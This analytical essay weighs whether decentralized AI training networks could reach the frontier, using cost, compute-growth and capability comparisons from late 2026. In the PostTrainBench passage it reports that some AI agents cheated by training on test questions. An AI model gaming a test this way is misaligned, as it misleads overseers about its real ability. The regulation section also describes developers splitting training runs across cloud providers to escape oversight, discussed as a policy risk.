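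Epoch AI based its $30 billion estimate for Bitcoin's equipment on figures from a mining company, IREN, which gave the cost of one exahash per second (10^18 guesses a second) as about $30 million. The chips cost $18.9 million, and the buildings and electrical equipment to supply their 15 megawatts of power cost another $11 million, at $0.75 million per megawatt. The whole network ran at about 943 exahashes per second. Epoch AI estimated that $30 billion would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times Astra's.

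The comparison with cryptocurrency mining is only about money, since mining chips can't do AI arithmetic. It assumes that a decentralized AI project could attract as much investment as the most successful cryptocurrency has attracted over its history. By contrast, renting the chips for Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.7 million, less than miners earned in an average hour of 2025.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is a closer comparison, although Epoch AI didn't use it. Until Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, its puzzle suited ordinary graphics cards, and Gensyn says that several million were used. Three million cards that each sustained 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s would do 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as Astra's run. This estimate ignores memory and slow connections, but it shows that paying people has already brought together enough graphics cards to supply the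 computation for a 2026 frontier run.

### Bitcoin's scale in late 2026

The Bitcoin network has shrunk a little since Epoch AI made its estimate. ChinaTechNews reports that the network's speed fell from a peak above 1,000 exahashes per second in late 2025 to about 868 by late July 2026. At IREN's price, equipment for 868 exahashes per second costs $26 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so that sum still buys roughly the same 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

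The centralized rivals have grown much faster. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment for Anthropic. At the $38 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the site probably cost about $39 billion to build, more than all of Bitcoin's mining equipment. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, more than twice what all Bitcoin miners were paid in 2025.

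Gensyn argued from electricity use instead, in an essay from about 2024. Bitcoin used about 150 terawatt-hours a year, a hundred times as much as the largest AI training clusters then planned, and Gensyn expected paid networks to stay several times bigger than AI data centres. Paid networks have not kept that lead. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which are only part of the total, have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts and typically draw 60–80% of it, or 107 to 143 terawatt-hours a year.

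### Would a paid AI network stay decentralized?

People mined Bitcoin on ordinary computers in 2009, moved to graphics cards in 2010, and began using chips that can only mine in 2013. A gaming card would now take about 1.7 million years on average to find a block, even at ten billion guesses a second. Anyone may still mine, but the public has mostly left, and mining has become a business for companies with cheap electricity and warehouses full of machines. Most miners also join pools, which combine members' guesses and share the coins, because they prefer small, steady payments to rare, large ones. The two largest pools assemble close to half of all blocks.

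Specialized chips would push home users out of an AI network less quickly. A good gaming card has about a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic and costs far less than a third as much. Gensyn is right that consumer devices often beat data-centre chips on performance per dollar. Limited memory and slow connections keep home users out, and big operators already have the advantage in both.

The miners themselves provide some evidence about where paid computing goes. Several of the largest, including Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf, have signed multibillion-dollar data-centre deals with AI companies, and ChinaTechNews puts the total value of Hut 8's contracts at $26.6 billion. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (April 2026) reported that the big miners were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year. These firms have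 power, buildings and years of experience with being paid in a volatile digital currency, so they are the most likely firms to build large nodes for decentralized training. They chose instead to rent space and power to centralized rivals, presumably because a long contract with a large customer is easier to borrow against than tokens.

The same episode shows how quickly paid contributors leave. Mining difficulty has dropped 19.9% from its November 2025 peak, the third-deepest fall since specialized chips took over. Bitcoin's software compensates by making the puzzle easier, but a training run has no such adjustment. If a fifth of the nodes leave, the run must either take longer or finish on schedule with less training and a worse model.

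### Idle AI chips

Epoch AI's third pool was the largest. Epoch AI estimated that companies had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025, counting each chip by how many Nvidia H100s would match its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Each of the biggest data centres then held less than 2% of that total. Some of the chips must be idle at any moment, so in principle a network could borrow a great deal of computing power.

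The stock has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. The total then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which makes about 31 million by mid-2026. This counts chips that buyers have received, and some weren't running yet. One percent of them, at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, would do

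310,000 × 0.3 × (1.98 × 10^15) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

A network that could borrow one chip in a hundred would therefore have more computing than OpenAI used for Astra.

Very few of those chips are both idle and available. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they are unlikely to lend chips to a network that competes with them or their customers. Frontier laboratories probably used less than half of the total then, but most of the rest was also busy with work such as choosing what people see on Instagram, generating video or running open-weight models. Data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity, which suggests that some chips are idle. But part of the gap comes from maintenance and from chips working below full power, so the idle share must be smaller than 20–40%.

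Idle time also tends to come in short periods. A chip that is free for two hours between customers could spend much of that time downloading the model and catching up with the other nodes. An owner whose chip is free for longer can usually rent it out. Chip prices per hour rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply in November. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of computing for AI agents soon. The pool of chips has roughly doubled since 2025, but the opportunity to use them cheaply has probably shrunk.

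### The economics of one gaming card

The table compares a gaming card with a rented H100, each running at roughly 30% of its peak. The gaming card sustains 10^14 FLOP/s at that rate. The card and the rest of the PC draw about 550 watts, or 13.2 kilowatt-hours a day. The assumed prices are 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and $3 an hour for the H100.

| | Gaming card at home | Rented H100 |
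|---|---|---|
| FLOP per day | 8.6 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Cost per day | $2 | $72 |
| Cost per 10^18 FLOP | $0.23 | $2.78 |

On these figures the home card is twelve times cheaper. Including the price of the card, $2,000 spread over three years, roughly doubles its cost to 44 cents per 10^18 FLOP, which is still six times cheaper. These estimates make decentralized training look like an overlooked bargain.

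Losses from training over the internet wipe out most of the savings. Combined results from Pluralis and from Belilovsky and colleagues suggest that a network needs nearly four times as much arithmetic as a data centre to train an equally good model, which would raise the 44 cents to about $1.75. With German electricity at around 40 cents a kilowatt-hour, the home card would cost about $3.30 for the same useful work, more than the rented H100.

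The losses also limit what a network can afford to pay. An H100 does only a quarter as much useful work on the decentralized network, so someone who could rent one for $72 a day should offer no more than about $18 for it there. Its owner would earn much more by renting it out in the ordinary way. By the same reasoning, a gaming card's work is worth about $6 a day, which leaves the owner $4 after electricity. If the card could earn 30 cents an hour on a rental marketplace, or $7.20 a day, the owner should choose that instead. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports on companies that want to build such a business and describes its profitability as unproven.

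A network can pay more than the work is worth if it pays in its own new tokens and people buy them hoping the price will rise. Gensyn presents this as an advantage because early contributors can earn unusually large rewards while the network is small. It also says the main danger is paying for a large supply of computing that nobody wants to use. Bitcoin has survived on new coins for years, but an AI network that did so would depend on investors' willingness to buy its tokens for every run.

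Some owners would join anyway. SETI@home's keenest volunteers bought GPUs just to run it, and a few people have free electricity or need the heat. Owners of older cards may be unable to rent them out. But these contributors mostly have the least suitable hardware.

### Counting every home computer

Advocates tend to start from how many machines exist. Gensyn wants to use "all of the world's compute", including laptops, gaming PCs and eventually phones. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Jake Brukhman (2026) argues that people who see only a contest between the United States and China are missing a third competitor. Brukhman invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he, like Gensyn, has a stake in the answer.

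Participation is a bigger problem for this argument than hardware. The world has well over a billion personal computers, but BOINC in 2018 and Folding@home at its pandemic peak each had only around one device for every thousand of them. Matching Astra in 100 days would take about 1.2 million of the gaming cards in the table with no losses, and about 4.6 million with the fourfold loss. Ethereum's miners probably had a similar number of cards, but most of those were too small for Pluralis's system, and the miners were paid enough to buy cards specifically for mining.

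Vijay Pande, who founded Folding@home, is among the doubters. In June 2026 he expected people to use consumer devices to run models locally, which needs no coordination with strangers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Launches Free Tool That Links Idle Computers* (2026) describes PAIR, which makes this easier by letting the computers in one home pool their idle graphics cards to run AI models and agents. Owners who use it get the whole benefit of their cards and have less idle time to lend to others.

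Other companies are more interested in people's homes than in their computers. According to Monitor's *Razpršeni domovi namesto podatkovnih centrov* (2026), a Slovenian report, firms running pilot projects in the United States offer householders up to $2,000 a month to host machines with powerful GPUs. The houses already have electricity connections, at a time when many towns object to new data centres. However, home internet is less reliable, and a technician has to visit each house to make repairs. If the firm owns the machines, it is a centralized rival that rents space for its hardware in many homes.

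## When, if ever, could decentralized networks reach the AI frontier?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralized networks were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. The largest decentralized training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute behind xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held.

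### How the date moves

If one side grows 20-fold in a year and the other fivefold, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size. The time needed to close it is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

A gap of exactly 1,000 would take ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4, or 5.0 years, to close. Epoch AI's figure of five and a half years fits a gap of about 2,000, which is also within its range. The table starts from December 2025 and changes one input at a time.

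| Change | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (gap 1,000, growth 20-fold and fivefold) | 5.0 | Late 2030 |
| Gap of 8,300, counting from INTELLECT-1 | 6.5 | Mid-2032 |
| Networks waste three quarters of their computing | 6.0 | Late 2031 |
| Frontier runs grow fourfold a year | 4.3 | Spring 2030 |
| Frontier runs grow sixfold a year | 5.7 | Autumn 2031 |
| Decentralized runs grow 14-fold a year | 6.7 | Autumn 2032 |
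| Decentralized runs grow tenfold a year | 10.0 | Late 2035 |
| Decentralized runs grow fivefold a year | Never | |

A fourfold error in the size of the gap moves the date by only one year. The growth rate of decentralized runs matters far more and is the least certain input. Epoch AI reports a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which is about 14-fold a year over five years, so the figure of 20 presumably comes from a line fitted through all the runs. The first runs were also tiny, and multiplying a hobby project by 20 is much easier than multiplying a run that already needs millions of dollars' worth of chips.

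The trends would also have to continue until training runs were absurdly large. Five more years of fivefold growth would take a frontier run from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^30. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster of 2025 chips could do about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The larger run would need about thirty such clusters for that long, and a decentralized network would have to match them. A network with equipment worth as much as that of Bitcoin's miners would have about a five-hundredth of what it needed.

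Epoch AI thought that decentralized networks could support training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their growth could therefore last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, they would reach that limit in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Fourfold annual growth would take three to six years, so Epoch AI may have used the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes instead of the rate at which the networks grow. If so, the networks would run out of machines well before they caught up.

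### The trend in 2026

Decentralized runs did not grow 20-fold in 2026. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is still the largest finished run with a known total. Much of its computing took place in 2025, because Templar, Covenant AI's training project, launched it that September. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by late 2026, and nobody has reported one.

The trend is also weak over a longer period. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 15 months later, so compute grew roughly fivefold a year, which only matches the frontier's long-run rate. Frontier runs seem to have grown more slowly than usual too, from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra 14 months later. Even so, Astra used about 2,100 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Restarting Epoch AI's calculation from that gap, with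 its original growth rates, gives another five and a half years, so the projected date for catching up has moved back by a year in the space of a year.

Runs this large are rare, so a single one could put the trend back on course. There have been two announcements of that kind. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, split the model into 16 stages across single GPUs in five American data centres, and the network trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have side by side. But the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. A model of that size should train on about two trillion tokens, which would take seven years at the run's 9,000 tokens a second. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it is an impressive one.

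The other announcement concerned Bittensor's Subnet 3, where Covenant AI had trained its model before leaving. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described the plan to train a trillion-parameter model there. By the Chinchilla rule, an ordinary model of that size needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 250 times Covenant-72B's total, though a mixture of experts would need less. By August the subnet had released a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

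Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran for 70 days from June 2026. Contestants took the current champion model, trained it privately on any data and hardware, and submitted the result. The network tested both models on the same passages and replaced the champion only if the challenger's loss was lower by a set margin that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Stockfish's developers use Fishtest to choose changes to the engine in much the same way.

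A contest like this needs no fast connections, because the contestants' machines never exchange gradients. But their computing isn't combined as it is in Covenant-72B's method. Each advance is limited to what one contestant can manage alone, and only 203 of 2,163 challengers won, so most of the work was wasted. Contestants didn't have to disclose their computing, so there is no FLOP total to compare with the trend. The pool of text behind the tests held a little over four trillion tokens, and training a model of this size on all of it once would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Covenant-72B used.

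### The gap in capability

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale hasn't changed since the forecast, though individual scores shift slightly when new results come in. INTELLECT-1 scored around 98 in December 2025 and 100.2 in September 2026, with a range of 90 to 106. The later score is level with that of Meta's LLaMA-13B from February 2023.

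Covenant-72B has no ECI score, but LLaMA-2-70B, which it roughly matched, scores 113.6. Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on ten of the eleven tests that Dendrite Holdings reports. On the seven tests in the earlier comparison, Teutonic-I averages 73.2% and LLaMA-2-70B averages 71.3%. Teutonic-I's developers haven't documented their test settings or said whether they checked for test questions in the training text, so an ECI score of 120 is a generous guess for the model.

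| Date | Best decentralized model | ECI | Best model overall | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | INTELLECT-1 | 100.2 | OpenAI's o1-mini | 136.6 | 36 |
| March 2026 | Covenant-72B | 113.6 (borrowed) | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 45 |
| November 2026 | Teutonic-I | 120 (guess) | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 54 |

The 174 comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, and the other scores for companies' models from Epoch AI's list of September.

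The best decentralized model of late 2026 is at least three years and eight months behind the frontier in capability. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and even the bottom of its range, 121, is above the guess for Teutonic-I. The compute lag is about four years and nine months, assuming fivefold growth. The capability lag is shorter because a 2026 developer has better training text and methods than anyone had in 2022.

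When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that held across the whole range, a 54-point gap would mean tasks about 2,000 times longer. It surely doesn't hold exactly for a model like Teutonic-I, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, but it gives an idea of the gap's size.

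Decentralized models are also falling further behind in points. They gained about 10 points a year between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. The frontier has gained 14 a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year before that. If the frontier keeps its current pace, decentralized developers would have to gain about 25 points a year to close a 54-point gap in five years.

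### Cheaper capability and borrowed models

Decentralized developers could close part of this gap without more compute by using better training recipes. Marin's Snowball used a quarter of Covenant-72B's compute, and Feuer estimates that it is about as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Epoch AI scores the two gpt-oss models at 137 and 141, a level the frontier reached in late 2024. If Feuer is right, a good recipe would cut the lag by about a year and a half. Marin publishes its recipes, and Hall reports that switching to a mixture of experts made an earlier Marin model 3.6 times cheaper to train in practice, and 6.7 times in theory. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used ordinary designs, so decentralized developers have hardly used this saving. They would still need to show that the recipe works over slow connections.

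Cheaper training helps centralized labs as well as decentralized networks, so it lets networks reach a given level of capability sooner but doesn't by itself shorten their lag behind the frontier.

A network could close most of the gap by starting from a model that a company has released. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it scores 157.3. The frontier had passed that level only four months earlier, with GPT-5.4 Pro. A network that started from Kimi K3 in December 2026 would be about nine months behind the frontier instead of nearly four years. It could then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which is the easiest kind of training to spread over the internet. Kryś and colleagues single it out as well suited to networks.

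INTELLECT-2 followed this plan with Alibaba's QwQ-32B and barely improved on that model. The best open-weight models are also large. DeepSeek-V3, already two years old, has 671 billion parameters, and a node that generates attempts with it at one byte per parameter needs as much memory as 28 gaming cards have.

The plan also leaves the network dependent on the companies it wants to rival. Moonshot did the expensive part, and the network can't go much beyond what Moonshot chooses to release. Brukhman himself notes that Alibaba has released three closed models in a row and that Meta is hedging. Kimi K3's score may also slightly overstate its ability, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks.

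AI itself could make it easier for decentralized networks to reach the frontier. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents get ten hours on a single H100 to improve a small open model. The best agent in early 2026 scored 23.2%, up from 9.9% for an agent from September 2025, while the human teams that had tuned the same models scored 51.1%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. Clark imagines models that could soon improve an open-weight model unaided, and anyone with one good chip could use them.

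### A rival that keeps going

AI agents will help the leaders at least as much. OpenAI and Anthropic can use their newest models in their own research before anyone else can buy them, and they have far more computing power to test the agents' ideas. They also keep many of their methods secret. Leela's developers caught up after DeepMind had stopped training AlphaZero and published its settings, but the AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep training their models and not to publish their methods.

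The difference in money is about as large as the difference in compute. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known decentralized-training start-ups had raised about $145 million between them. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* reports that Anthropic had $134 billion in cash, more than 900 times as much. That money also pays for things idle machines can't supply, such as expert-written training data and reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

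The start-ups' own targets show how hard it is to reach the frontier. According to Kryś and colleagues, Prime Intellect aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. On the ECI, o3 scores 147, and no model that a network has pretrained comes close.

### One owner, many sites

Companies can also use every technique that makes decentralized training possible, but they often don't need to. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, beside gas power plants with spare capacity and linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Every site would hold a full copy of the 72-trillion-parameter model and exchange gradients after every batch, a method that would take thousands of years over home connections.

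In this plan the sites need about 4.8 seconds to process a batch. Neighbouring sites then exchange gradients over links of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second, a hundred million times as fast as a typical home upload. At 16 bits per number, one exchange takes

72 × 10^12 × 16 ÷ (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.19 seconds

The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to cover the distance, so the exchanges would lengthen the run by less than 5%. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

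Google has split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its sites, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power, because permits and engineering are simpler, and to split training across sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

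A company that can't get 10 gigawatts in one place can get 500 megawatts in each of twenty. This makes it less likely that electricity shortages will stall the companies while decentralized networks draw power from sockets everywhere, which is one of the advocates' hopes.

### The case for the networks

Brukhman makes the optimistic case most fully. He points out that critics first called decentralized training impossible, then too expensive, then too small, and that each objection has since proved wrong. He compares the AI companies to IBM, which believed serious computing belonged on mainframes until the personal computer arrived. He also thinks networks could solve a problem that open-weight companies can't, since a model costs a fortune to build and almost nothing to copy. In his view, a network could pay contributors a share of the model's income, so that nobody has to absorb the loss.

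Brukhman runs CoinFund, which invests in companies that build decentralized AI, and the facts he presents favour that approach. He says that thousands of GPUs trained Pluralis-8B, but contributors connected 330 machines over the whole run, and at one point in May Pluralis's own dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the network's computing power. He cites Epoch AI for the claim that networks are growing four times as fast as data centres and concludes that the only question is when the gap will close. He leaves out Epoch AI's own answer to that question, and the 2026 runs don't show the growth he relies on.

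The comparison with personal computers doesn't quite fit either. They beat mainframes because each one did useful work for its owner, without having to share a single calculation with a million others. The closest equivalent today is a laptop running an open-weight model.

His argument about specialized models is better. A model for one branch of biology or materials science doesn't need 10^27 FLOP, and scientists who hold the data might prefer to train it together without handing the data over. Kryś and colleagues also see private data as a possible advantage for decentralized training, since hospitals or carmakers could keep their records on their own machines. None of this requires a network to reach the frontier. But a small team with a rented cluster could train many of the same models, so the case for decentralized training rests on data that its owners won't send to anyone.

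Clark can imagine networks supplying models for people's devices while companies keep the strongest ones. That seems more likely than a network overtaking OpenAI. Epoch AI similarly thinks networks could produce larger open models that trail the frontier.

### Rules that depend on visible data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI depend on governments knowing who has enough computing power to train a powerful model. Some rules impose extra duties on models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as one threshold. A decentralized network could cross a fixed threshold long before it caught up with the frontier. Starting from Covenant-72B's total, training compute would reach 10^25 FLOP in about one year if it grew 20-fold annually, or in just under two years if it grew fivefold.

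Kryś and colleagues worry about open networks, but also about developers who might hide their training runs. A developer could divide one run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest job, which they call compute structuring. Methods like DiLoCo make this easier because the pieces rarely need to communicate. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval further to disguise the pattern. To detect this, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues also point out that if a network had no central operator, a government would have nobody to order to stop a dangerous run or model. No network is that decentralized yet. Pluralis could have ended its run at any time, and Covenant-72B's contributors depended on validators and token payments.

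Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and governments can follow their chip purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing, and nobody can lay thousands of kilometres of fibre in secret. This argument is convincing for single owners but covers open networks less well, because they use the ordinary internet. However, those networks have been using data-centre chips, which somebody has to buy or rent.

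For a regulator, how far networks lag behind the frontier matters more than when they might catch up. If the lag stayed near four years, a network could pretrain a model with the abilities of 2026's best around the end of 2030. Companies that release open-weight models would get there much sooner (Moonshot's lag was four months), so for now they spread capabilities far faster than networks do. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to matter more if those companies stop releasing their models. Epoch AI adds that decentralized projects limit the reach of regulation, since rules enforced through large data centres can't control models small enough for a network to train.

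Reinforcement learning is harder to plan for. Transformer notes that it needs less communication than pretraining, so as it makes up more of training, even large companies may have less need for the huge sites and fibre routes that are easy to watch. Ege Erdil cautioned in the same article that researchers didn't yet understand this kind of training well.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication methods change how a developer can arrange computing but don't reduce the amount needed. They suggest extending the controls to fast memory and to the equipment that links chips within a single machine. Covenant-72B's nodes, each with eight linked chips, relied on both.
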